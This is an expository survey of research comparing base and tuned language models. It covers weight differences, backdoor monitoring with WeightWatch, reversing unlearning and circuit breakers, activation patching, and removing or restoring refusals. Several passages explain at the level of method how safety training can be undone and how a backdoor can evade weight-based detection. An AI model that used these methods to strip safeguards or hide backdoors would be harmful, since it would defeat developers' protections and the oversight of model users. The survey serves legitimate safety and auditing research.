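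The effect exists, but it may be less of a paradox than it sounds. Under the identity, stronger tuning means larger rewards. If tuning had raised the greeting's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.6, its implied reward would be 1.39 instead of 1.10, and there would be more to reverse. If the identity held exactly, an attacker could make up for weak tuning by reversing it more strongly. A developer who held back on safety training for fear of this effect would then gain no protection, and ordinary users would get a less safe model. Tuning that separates harmful replies from other replies more cleanly could still backfire, but the experiment varied only the strength of the tuning.

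The public models offer a little more evidence. Of the three tuned models that share a vocabulary, the tuned Llama 2 was the safest when prompted to misbehave, followed by Vicuna and then Beaver. Zhou and colleagues paired each with the Llama 1 base model at the same reversal strength. As the claim predicts, the safest tuned model gave the highest harmful rate and the least safe gave the lowest, at 33.5%, 32.0% and 24.7% respectively. With the Llama 2 base model, the rates were 42.2%, 41.3% and 31.8%. The order did not hold with Alpaca, where Beaver, which was tuned from Alpaca, had the highest rate at 47.0%. These results can't settle much, because there are only three models, they differ in many other ways, and the top two rates with each Llama base model are very close.

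West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that training a model to distinguish good from bad more sharply also makes it easier to flip the model from one to the other while leaving everything else unchanged. Their opinion article does not cite this experiment, and its three examples illustrate the idea without measuring it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) offers some theoretical support. It contains a proof that if a model can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved part, a suitable prompt can always bring out the bad part. The prompt can be shorter when the bad behaviour is easier to distinguish.

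The most recent related evidence comes from training models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better alignment scores before this training lost more (a correlation of −0.60, which held after allowing for model size). Part of this is expected, since a model with a higher score has more to lose. The losses also look like a return towards the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* found that Qwen models trained on insecure code assigned a harmful reply about the same probability as their base models did. This is an erosion of safety training, and it doesn't directly support the idea that safety training can make a model worse than if it had never had any.

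### What later work did with the comparison

There is no known independent replication of emulated disalignment from 2025 or 2026, nor any known published reply to it, so it is unclear how well the method works on current models. Their base versions have often seen instruction data in pretraining, and their post-training is much longer than in earlier models. However, researchers have adopted the comparison of outputs, mostly to inspect models before release.

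*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire, 2025) describes a technique that exaggerates the changes made by tuning, instead of reversing them, to reveal side effects too rare for normal testing to catch. In one experiment, Goodfire trained a model with a billion weights on medical advice, 5% of it bad. About 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question were harmful, and exaggerating the changes raised that to 1 in 30. Goodfire acknowledges that the technique overstates how common these side effects are.

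An auditor can also learn what a model was taught without having it write anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran base and tuned models over ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose scores tuning had raised most often. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. Its raised tokens included one group about baking, one about programming, and one made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings in the training documents. In a model with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of those biases. Like emulated disalignment, the method works only if the two models split text into the same tokens.

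*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), a study of rare coding errors, is the closest thing to a test of the original mechanism. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, after which some mistakes became too rare to count. They then reversed the change in the model's outputs, going past the starting model until the mistakes were common enough to measure, and used the results to estimate how often the trained model would make them. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, some of which had taken hundreds of thousands of attempts. This is good evidence that reversing a change in outputs can bring back what training suppressed, and in a newer model than any Zhou and colleagues used. But the researchers had trained in the habits themselves, and reversing such narrow habits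 is very different from undoing a developer's full safety training.

Reichherzer and colleagues cite emulated disalignment as a use of the same contrast. Their only remark on the risk of their own method is that anyone able to run it already has the less safe of the two models. This is also true of emulated disalignment, and it limits how much risk the attack can add to a release that includes the base model.

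## Reading what tuning changed from the weight difference

Comparing outputs can miss a behaviour that appears only in response to an input nobody has tried. The weight difference between a base model and its tuned version still contains that behaviour, but it is hard to find among billions of unlabelled numbers. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) introduced WeightWatch, a method that identifies the largest changes and monitors for text that activates them. They built it to detect hidden behaviour in models that someone else has tuned. The same information also let them partly reverse two safeguards.

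### Adding and subtracting skills

The idea that a weight difference has usable structure goes back at least to 2022. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) trained a model on one task, subtracted the original weights and called the result a task vector, $\tau$. They then made new models by adding some multiple of it to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,\tau$$

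Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction from tuning, which should make the model worse at the task.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used weight subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. The model was first trained on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, and the resulting weight change was then subtracted from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to avoid the toxic comments eliminated toxic output but destroyed its ability to predict text.

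Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so subtracting one mostly doesn't affect the other tasks. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) called this kind of separation "weight disentanglement" and concluded that task arithmetic depends on it. But each of these vectors came from training on one narrow task. A developer's post-training teaches many things together, and subtracting the whole change returns the base model, as in the four-weight example.

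In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which certain pairings of task and subject counted as unsafe, then added safety training as a separate last stage. They also ran similar checks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. In the small models, the weight change acted almost entirely on unsafe inputs, through a few directions. Enlarging this change strengthened refusals without reducing performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that the weight change had little effect on them.

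### Ranking the changes and watching them

WeightWatch finds the main directions of change with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces. Each piece consists of an input pattern, an output direction and a strength. When the input pattern appears, the piece pushes the output in its direction, in proportion to its strength. Suppose tuning changed a small matrix like this:

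$$\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\-3&8\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}+5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece responds to the second input activation and pushes the output towards $(0.6,\,0.8)$ with strength 10. The second piece responds to the first activation and is half as strong. If the second activation is large only at the end of a letter, the stronger piece may be the habit of adding a greeting. We can't derive that label from the mathematics, though, and one piece can mix several habits.

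Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 40 strongest output directions in each layer. As the model processes text, WeightWatch measures how closely its activations point along each direction, using cosine similarity. Ordinary traffic establishes a normal range for every direction. Suppose the range for the greeting direction is $-0.3$ to $0.7$. A token with activations $(4,3)$ has a similarity of

$$\frac{4\times0.6+3\times0.8}{5}=0.96$$

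so WeightWatch flags the text, then widens the range to include the new value.

The chance of a false alarm has a simple upper bound. Suppose the monitor has processed $n-1$ ordinary texts and another ordinary one arrives. If all $n$ come from the same mix, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new text sets a record high with probability $1/n$. The same goes for a record low. With $t$ directions, the probability of any false alarm is therefore at most about

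$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has $t=1{,}280$. To keep the bound at 1%, $n$ has to be $2\times1{,}280/0.01=256{,}000$ texts, and doubling the number of texts halves the bound.

The bound is cautious. Zhong and Raghunathan set most of their ranges with about 45,000 texts, which gives a bound of over 5%, but the actual false alarm rate was usually under 1%. One likely reason is that an odd text tends to fall outside the ranges along many directions at once, while the bound counts each direction as a separate alarm. They also raised an alarm only when a text passed the edge of a range by a small margin. The bound assumes that new traffic resembles the old, so a service could get many more false alarms if its users suddenly took up a new subject.

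### What the monitor caught

The main test used backdoors, which are behaviours planted during training that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Here, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, and report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations on first encounter, with false alarms under 1%.

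Eight of the nine results fit that description. In the ninth, WeightWatch flagged only 67%. The researchers attribute this to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges may already have covered them. That is plausible, but when they repeated the training with rarer triggers, the rate rose only to 70%, though the model from that run was somewhat incoherent.

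They also tested three models that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or content. They used WeightWatch to detect conversations about whatever each model was supposed to have forgotten. It flagged 91% of these conversations for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% for one with a "circuit breaker", a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. It flagged only 36.21% for Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The false alarm rate was below 2% for all three models.

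In most of these tests, the "base" was already a chat model, taken from immediately before the backdoor or unlearning training. Subtracting its weights from those of the tuned model leaves little besides the behaviour of interest, so the difference is much easier to interpret than the difference between a pretrained model and a finished assistant.

### The same test without the base model

Five of the backdoored models are an exception because their creators planted the backdoor during preference training, starting from the Llama 2 7B base model, so the weight difference covered all of that training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the detection on these models twice, once on the weight difference and once on the tuned weights alone. The table gives the percentage of triggered conversations that each version flagged.

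| Backdoored model | With the base model | Without the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 45 |
| 4 | 100 | 43 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Without the base model, the method caught every triggered conversation for two models but did no better than chance for one. The table understates the advantage of having the base model, because the researchers let the version without it raise false alarms on about 10% of ordinary texts, compared with under 1% for the version with it. Random alarms at that higher rate would have caught about 10% of the triggered conversations, more than the version without the base model caught for the model where it did worst.

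The researchers suspect that noise from a model's random starting weights is the main cause. Subtracting the base model's weights cancels this noise, along with everything the model learned in pretraining. Without subtraction, the strongest directions in a matrix can reflect either of these, and a small change made late in training may not be among them.

This is the most direct measurement so far of what a base model adds to an analysis of its tuned version, and the base model adds a lot. But the test covered only five models from one family and one type of backdoor. It also measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether reversing a safeguard depends as much on the base model. Reversing refusals clearly doesn't, since directional ablation works with the tuned model alone.

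### Recovering what unlearning suppressed

A direction that signals unlearned content may also help suppress it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this by removing flagged directions from the activations while the models ran, much as directional ablation removes a refusal direction.

On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, Zephyr-RMU scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The intervention raised its score to 56.2%, recovering 76.92% of the loss. In cybersecurity, the model regained 38.61% of the loss. Its score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed. These gains required a sensitive setting that also affected 8.54% of ordinary texts, and a more cautious setting recovered only about a quarter of the biology loss. Still, the result shows that much of the knowledge remained in the weights after unlearning.

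On the circuit breaker model, the strongest attack in the researchers' comparison succeeded on 9.6% of harmful requests. Their intervention, combined with a simple prompting technique, succeeded on 82.08%, though that type of prompting attack had never worked on this model by itself. The model's general abilities were again nearly unchanged. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, so some of the answers counted as successes may be wrong or useless.

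The intervention largely failed on the Harry Potter model, which its developers had trained on text that replaced facts about the books with invented ones. Afterward, the model's answers correctly placed the giant spider Aragog in the Harry Potter series, but they named R. L. Stine as the author and a planet called Hexaria as the spider's home. Replacing knowledge may be harder to undo than suppressing it, although one model is weak evidence, and training a model to give confident false answers has obvious drawbacks.

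Like emulated disalignment, these recoveries require the less protected model too, which limits the risk they add. The ordinary Zephyr model scores 63.7% on the biology test with no intervention, and the circuit breaker model's predecessor is Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose refusals are easy to remove. An attacker would do better to start from the earlier model unless the protected version had a useful new ability. The experiments are more worrying for developers who plan to rely on unlearning, since they show that it can leave knowledge recoverable. Zhong and Raghunathan note that Arditi and Chughtai had recovered a similar amount of knowledge from Zephyr-RMU in 2024, using labelled examples.

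### Auditing models that someone else has tuned

According to Zhong and Raghunathan, people had published more than 3,000 tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by July 2025, usually without the full training data. Anyone who uses one has to trust a stranger's training or find a way to check it. The weight difference is useful for checking because users can compute it without the publisher's help.

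The researchers tried an open-ended audit of three popular tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using their public base models. They ran a million conversations through each, collected the ones that scored highest and lowest along every direction, and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common. The summaries for Qwen mentioned emojis 26 times, compared with once for OLMo and twice for Llama. Given 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found such prompts in OLMo's public training data.

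These counts are useful as leads but don't reliably measure what tuning changed. OLMo used emojis four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's tuning data but produced no matching direction. This kind of audit also can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations, and a secret trigger probably wouldn't appear in them.

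Two studies from November 2026 tried to get around this by reading the weight difference without running any text through the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in a handful of harmless fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

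The method failed against an attacker who knew about it. When Khilar penalised high scores during the backdoor training, the method no longer found the trigger and the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also restored the base values of all the weights the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So a behaviour can leave a clear trace in one part of the weight difference even when other parts are enough to produce it, and an outsider can't count on deleting it by resetting the weights where the trace appears.

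In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could detect a backdoor that made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The language model read a one-page list of the tokens that the weight difference affects most, along with a description of what the tuning was meant to do. It caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, but it caught none of the 48 models with the backdoor in an adapter. When Bulut instead gave it a comparison of the base and tuned models' outputs on six sample tasks, it caught 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48.

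Bulut's results also show that a ranking of the largest changes can leave out most of the change. In the toy matrix above, the stronger of the two pieces holds 80% of the change, measured by squared size. In three of Bulut's models, the 16 strongest pieces of each matrix checked typically held only 15% to 19%.

A model-sharing site could start with a cruder check, measuring how far a new upload's weights have moved from those of the model it was built on. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents misuse their tools, found that poisoned models moved further than harmless ones trained with the same recipe. But all tuning moves the weights, and a site would rarely have a harmless model trained the same way to compare with.

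Nearly all of these checks need a trusted earlier version of the model, which is a good argument for publishing one. For a model that a stranger has tuned from Llama 2's chat version, the right comparison is the chat version. The pretrained base model matters most for checking what the original developer's own post-training did. The developer could instead give the base model to auditors privately, but that would exclude most of the people who now do this work. A determined attacker can also interfere with the comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that shuffling a model's internal dimensions would make subtraction meaningless, though the size of the resulting difference would reveal the shuffling.

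### Restoring refusals lost in later tuning

Defenders can also use an earlier version of a model to repair a safeguard. A model can lose refusals when someone tunes it for a specialised job. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to restore them without retraining the specialised model.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, located the refusal direction in an aligned chat model and wrote it into the weights of a specialised model built from it. This is roughly the reverse of the weight edit that removes refusals. In a version of Gemma 2 9B tuned for finance, the repair cut compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 21% to 0%, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 66% to 1%. Gains for Llama 2 were more uneven, and the same attack's success rate on a legal model fell only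 from 66% to 43%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.2 percentage points on average. In a preliminary test on a medical model, the direction from the earlier chat model worked better than the one found in the specialised model.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a chat model's refusals with a little training, then subtracted the damaged model's weights from the original's to get a "safety vector". An earlier repair method adds this kind of vector in full, which can have severe side effects. In one test, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned to sort questions by topic was 63% accurate and refused 4% of harmful requests. Adding the full vector raised refusals only to 33% and cut accuracy to 25%. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues added only the part that lay along the directions most active when the original model refuses harmful requests, which raised refusals to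 100% with accuracy at 64%.

### Why safety and helpfulness come mixed

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues concluded that safety occupies a small set of directions separate from general ability. If the weight difference between a base model and its tuned version divided this way, an outsider could delete the safety part and keep the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models and reached the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*.

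In one study, researchers took the strongest directions in the weight difference between each base model and its tuned version. Other researchers had treated these as safety directions. The study's researchers then trained the tuned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This part improved mathematics more after the mathematics training, and raised harmfulness more after the harmful training, than the part along random directions did. The same was true when they replaced the developer's full post-training with training on safe responses only. The strongest directions seem to be ones along which the model is easy to change for any purpose.

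They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm by deleting the components along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and reduced mathematical ability less.

A refusal depends on many of the same skills as a helpful reply, such as recognising a request and taking the assistant's role. Singular value decomposition sorts the changes by size, which doesn't necessarily reflect their purpose.

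The experimental results conflict less than the two conclusions do. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by the size of the weight change, while Zhou, Qiu and colleagues chose theirs by how the model responds to harmful requests, which the weight difference doesn't contain. The repair by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues shows that some directions can restore refusals with little loss of the abilities they measured, but not that safety as a whole is separate. Jain and colleagues found an almost pure safety change in models whose safety training was a separate stage, so they could subtract the version from just before it. Someone with only a pretrained base model and a finished assistant doesn't have that version, and has to look at the models' behaviour to work out which changes matter for refusal.

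## Copying internal activations from one model into the other

The weight difference doesn't show which of its many changes cause a particular behaviour. Activation patching can test this. A researcher runs one model, the donor, on a text and records its activations. The researcher then runs a second model, the recipient, on the same text, replaces some of its activations with the donor's and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the answer changes, the copied activations matter for that answer. Both models have to process the same text, or the change could come from the wording instead of the tuning.

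### Why the two models have to match

Take the habit of ending a letter with a greeting. Suppose that at the end of a letter each model computes two activations, one for how formal the letter is and one for how clearly it has ended. The base model computes $(4,1)$ and the tuned model $(4,3)$. The later layers ignore the first number and multiply the second to get a score for adding a greeting. The base model multiplies it by 1 and the tuned model by 2. Patching allows all four combinations:

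| Activations from | Base model's later layers | Tuned model's later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, $(4,1)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Tuned model, $(4,3)$ | 3 | 6 |

Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model cuts the score from 6 to 2, so the greeting mostly disappears.

Suppose tuning had also swapped the order of the two activations. The tuned model would compute $(3,4)$, its later layers would double the first number, and the score would still be 6. Users would notice no difference. But if a researcher copied in the base model's $(4,1)$, the later layers would double the 4, which stands for formality, and the score would rise to 8. Patching works only if both models use each activation for roughly the same thing.

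A tuned model's activations usually line up with its base model's, because tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them fairly little. With an adapter, the original weights don't change at all. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in Llama 3.1 8B and its base model. Of the ten early heads that most affected whether the model agreed with the user, seven were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten late ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) checked five base and tuned pairs by rotating one model's activations into the best alignment with the other's. The main result hardly changed (1.609 before rotation and 1.615 after), so the two sets of activations were probably aligned already.

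Other pairs match less well. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured how similarly base and tuned models arrange their activations at the point where the answer forms, on a scale where 1 means identically. Three model lines typically scored 0.65 to 0.85, but Google's Gemma 3 models scored 0.20 to 0.31. A low score is a reason to check each pair, but it doesn't prove that patching will fail, since the two models may just be about to give different answers.

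### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

In an exploratory study posted online in 2026, a researcher used patching to remove harmful behavior from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. The donor was the model they had started from, which was itself tuned and normally gives sensible medical advice.

The researcher divided the recipient into 1,008 parts and looked for those where copying in the donor's activations moved multiple-choice answers towards the safe option without lowering the score on science questions. The search ended with a set of 17 attention heads. An AI judge then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced each answer.

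| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model, unchanged | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Donor's activations copied into 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patched model was almost as safe as the clean one. For example, it based a child's dose on the child's weight, where the bad model recommended a flat 500 mg. Removing a single direction, which nearly eliminates refusals in many models, helped much less. Bad medical advice seems to depend on many small contributions, so the success of this method on refusal does not reliably predict its success on other behaviors. The heads that mattered were not the parts that the adapter had changed most (a rank correlation of −0.17), so ranking the weight changes by size would not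 have identified them.

The study covered two architectures with one training run each. Both bad models were adapters on unchanged weights, the easiest case for patching, and the researcher doubted that the results would carry over to a fully retrained model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method barely worked until the researcher loosened one setting. Safe answers then rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. On the same 30 questions, the patched Qwen model gave 25 safe answers and its clean donor gave 22, which shows how much these counts vary by chance. Putting three safe examples in the prompt also produced most of the improvement, without a donor or access to the activations.

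The researcher concluded that the technique can restore a model's safe behavior but not remove it. The evidence that it can't remove safe behavior is thin. The only reverse test added the single direction to the clean model, which reduced its safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. The researcher did not copy the bad model's activations into the clean one, which would have tested the claim directly.

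### Copying habits in both directions

Loos and Eberle (2026) ran that kind of test in *KV-Cache Patching*. They used adapters to train three tuned models, each with up to 8 billion weights, on 12 narrow tasks, one task at a time. They then swapped the KV caches of each new version and the model it came from. A KV cache is the record a model stores of each token as it processes text, and earlier text can affect later text only through this record.

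One of the habits was answering everything in German. The original model also answered in German when it used the German-speaking version's record of the prompt, and giving the German-speaking version the original's record largely removed the habit. Harmful behaviour also transferred. A Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the trained version's record throughout. Patching can therefore at least partly corrupt a model. The failure in the medical study probably came from relying on a single direction.

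Loos and Eberle also trained models to refuse harmless requests, and copying in the original model's activations mostly removed those refusals. Skills were more durable. Models trained to extract data or write out the pronunciation of Georgian words mostly kept the skill when they used the original model's activations for the prompt. Replacing the activations for the answer as well did more damage, and on one task 17% to 41% of the answers broke down into repetition.

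An attacker would want this pattern, in which the refusals are gone and the skills remain. But each model had learned only one thing, so the experiments don't show whether patching can remove a refusal while keeping a skill that the same model learned. A blanket refusal taught through a small adapter is also much simpler than a developer's safety training. Fully retrained models, the kind developers usually release, seemed to depend less on the record.

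### What happens with a true base model

In both of those studies, the donor was already a tuned model. Zhou and Laubrock patched activations between pretrained base models and their tuned versions, but neither measured refusals.

Zhou tested whether the later layers of a tuned model still work when they receive the base model's activations. The study covered five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion weights. For each prompt, Zhou found the first point where the two models predicted different next tokens and tried all four combinations of earlier and later layers, as in the greeting example. In that example, switching to the tuned model's later layers adds 1 to the score with the base model's activations and 3 with the tuned model's. In the real models, the switch raised the score of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's by 0.76 with the base model's activations and by 2.44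 with the tuned model's. These scores are logarithmic, so the odds roughly doubled in the first case and rose about elevenfold in the second.

Most of what the later layers learned therefore depends on changes in the earlier ones. If an outsider fed the base model's activations into a tuned model, much of its training would stop working, including parts the outsider wanted to keep. But in OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the later layers worked about as well on the base model's activations (3.43) as on OpenMath2's own (3.28).

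Zhou also tested one possible cause in a controlled experiment. Two groups of models learned to give identical answers in formats such as plain text or JSON, one from ordinary instructions and the other from made-up code words. In all six paired training runs, the later layers depended more on the earlier ones in the models trained with code words. So two models can behave alike and still respond differently to patching, depending on how they learned the behaviour. All these measurements concern the choice of particular tokens, and Zhou did not let the combined models write full replies.

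Laubrock studied judgements that post-training had changed, including whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. The base version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, almost always answered "False", even though a simple classifier could tell true from false perfectly using the model's activations. Laubrock's measure of accuracy is 0 for guessing, negative when a model tends to get true and false backwards, and at most 4.15 in this test. The first stage of post-training raised Apertus from −0.87 to 4.15. Copying the base model's activations for the few words after the statement into the tuned model lowered its score to −1.09, erasing the whole improvement. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model raised the base model's score to 4.15. In OLMo 2, the base model's activations removed most of the improvement.

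This is good evidence that activations from a true base model can undo something the tuned model learned in post-training. But the patched models sometimes did things that neither original did. Laubrock also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On summaries of textbook chapters, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the tuned one −0.04. With some of the tuned model's activations, the base model scored −0.48, well below both. Another hybrid, which took only its first layer from the tuned model, scored 0.73, above both. Hybrids scored close to the originals' range on a test of factual statements, so patching doesn't always cause this. Laubrock notes that both models were near chance on the authorship question, where a small disturbance can change the ranking of the texts.

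The same could happen with refusals. If a patched model answered a harmful request, that alone wouldn't show that patching had removed the effect of its refusal training and kept its abilities intact. Someone would also have to check whether the answers were any good.

An earlier study copied activations to make models safer. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained safer versions of three models with about 7 billion weights each and copied some of their activations into the pretrained base models. They copied about 3% to 6% of the neurons, meaning single activations inside a layer. On a safety score where lower is safer, the Llama 2 base model improved from 2.2 to −7.2, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained version. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

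Chen and colleagues also copied activations from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be safe. The recipient became more helpful and less safe in all three model families, and for Llama 2 the safety score worsened by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and slightly less helpful. The neurons that mattered for safety largely overlapped with those that mattered for helpfulness, so the two kinds of training were changing the same activations in different ways. This is some of the clearest evidence that copying activations between models can weaken a safeguard, but the donor was a second tuned model that the researchers had made, and the safety training used only small adapters.

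### Releasing an answer is easier than restoring a refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting a refusal takes as much intervention as stopping one. They patched activations between two runs of a single tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, the model had to answer a question with A or B. In the other, it got the same question with an instruction to withhold the answer. A simple classifier could still recover the withheld answer from the activations every time.

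Copying the activations for one token from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer in every case. Copying them in the other direction produced no refusals but halved the rate of correct answers. Liu and colleagues had to copy the activations for three tokens to get refusals in 84% of cases.

When the instruction to refuse was replaced with an instruction to give the wrong letter, copying activations at one token was enough in both directions. This suggests that the imbalance is specific to refusing, rather than common to all instructions that override the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong letter, unlike a refusal, is still one of the two available answers. A similar imbalance appeared in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and larger Qwen models, and on a filtered set of realistic harmful requests, but most of the evidence comes from models that were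 told to withhold harmless answers.

This seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues, who could both cause and remove refusals with a single direction. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with the average difference between their two runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding this difference stopped the correct answers, but producing refusals in 84% of cases required four times that strength. In two larger Qwen models, adding or removing it had very little effect. The two groups studied different behaviors, and a model told to keep quiet about option B may not use the same mechanism as one declining a dangerous request.

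If the imbalance holds for safety training, attackers would need a smaller change than someone repairing the model. They may not need a second model either. *Activation Surgery* (2026) suppressed refusals using activations from the same model's response to a harmless prompt.

### Whether to run the donor instead

Anyone who can copy activations from a donor model already has that model and could run it instead. The medical study accepts this objection where the tuned model has nothing else to offer, but argues that people usually want to keep what tuning added. That reply is reasonable in general, but the experiment doesn't support it, because the bad-advice model had learned nothing worth keeping and the study did not test whether a useful new skill would survive the repair. Loos and Eberle's results on skills support it better.

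The objection is weaker when the donor is a pretrained base model, because a base model makes a poor assistant. Patching would be attractive if it removed the tuned model's refusals and kept its helpfulness. Zhou's results suggest this would be difficult, because so much of a tuned model's training depends on activations that patching would replace. The overlap that Chen and colleagues found between safety and helpfulness also suggests it would be difficult.

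Patching is also less convenient than further training or directional ablation, which need only the tuned model and produce ordinary weights. Patching needs both models in memory, and the medical study did not produce a version that writes the repair permanently into the weights. An attacker would have little reason to choose patching unless it removed refusals more cleanly than the other two methods.

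### The missing experiment

No known study has removed refusals at scale by patching activations from a true base model into its tuned version, but this doesn't show that the method would fail. Several experiments come close. *Command-V* (2025) describes suppressing a model's refusals by transferring behaviour from another model, but it relied on adapters trained on the donor. Loos and Eberle cite work from October 2026 by Lin and colleagues as evidence that reusing a base model's cache can remove intended safety behaviour. In this line of research, however, "base" often means whichever model the latest tuning started from, which may be a finished chat model.

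Existing results leave it unclear whether copying activations from the base model would remove refusals. Laubrock's experiments show that base activations can erase a judgement learned in post-training, so they might also erase a refusal. But some base models refuse many harmful requests themselves, so their activations wouldn't always produce a willing answer. A convincing test would use models that developers have released, measure the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals, and compare patching with directional ablation on the same models.

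## Releases without a base model: gpt-oss and the recovery of hidden weights

Subtracting weights and copying activations between models both require the base model, which a developer can decline to publish. In August 2025, OpenAI released two tuned reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b with 116.8 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b with 20.9 billion, without the base model of either. Reversing the tuning through the outputs would also be difficult. That method works with any base model that has the same vocabulary, but gpt-oss uses an extended version of the vocabulary from OpenAI's closed models, and other developers' base models probably don't share it.

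An outsider can remove the refusals without the base model, because directional ablation and further training need only the tuned weights. OpenAI didn't present the missing base model as a safeguard. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention a base model or give a reason for keeping one private. The protections it describes are a filter on the pretraining text, aimed mainly at hazardous biology, and post-training that teaches the models to refuse. OpenAI accepted that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it could not then revoke access.

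Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a commentary from the day of the release, considered the lack of a base model predictable but a real loss for researchers. It also predicted that OpenAI would publish a method for stopping people from training away a released model's safeguards. The paper that came with gpt-oss instead described how OpenAI's staff trained away the safeguards themselves to find out how dangerous the resulting model would be.

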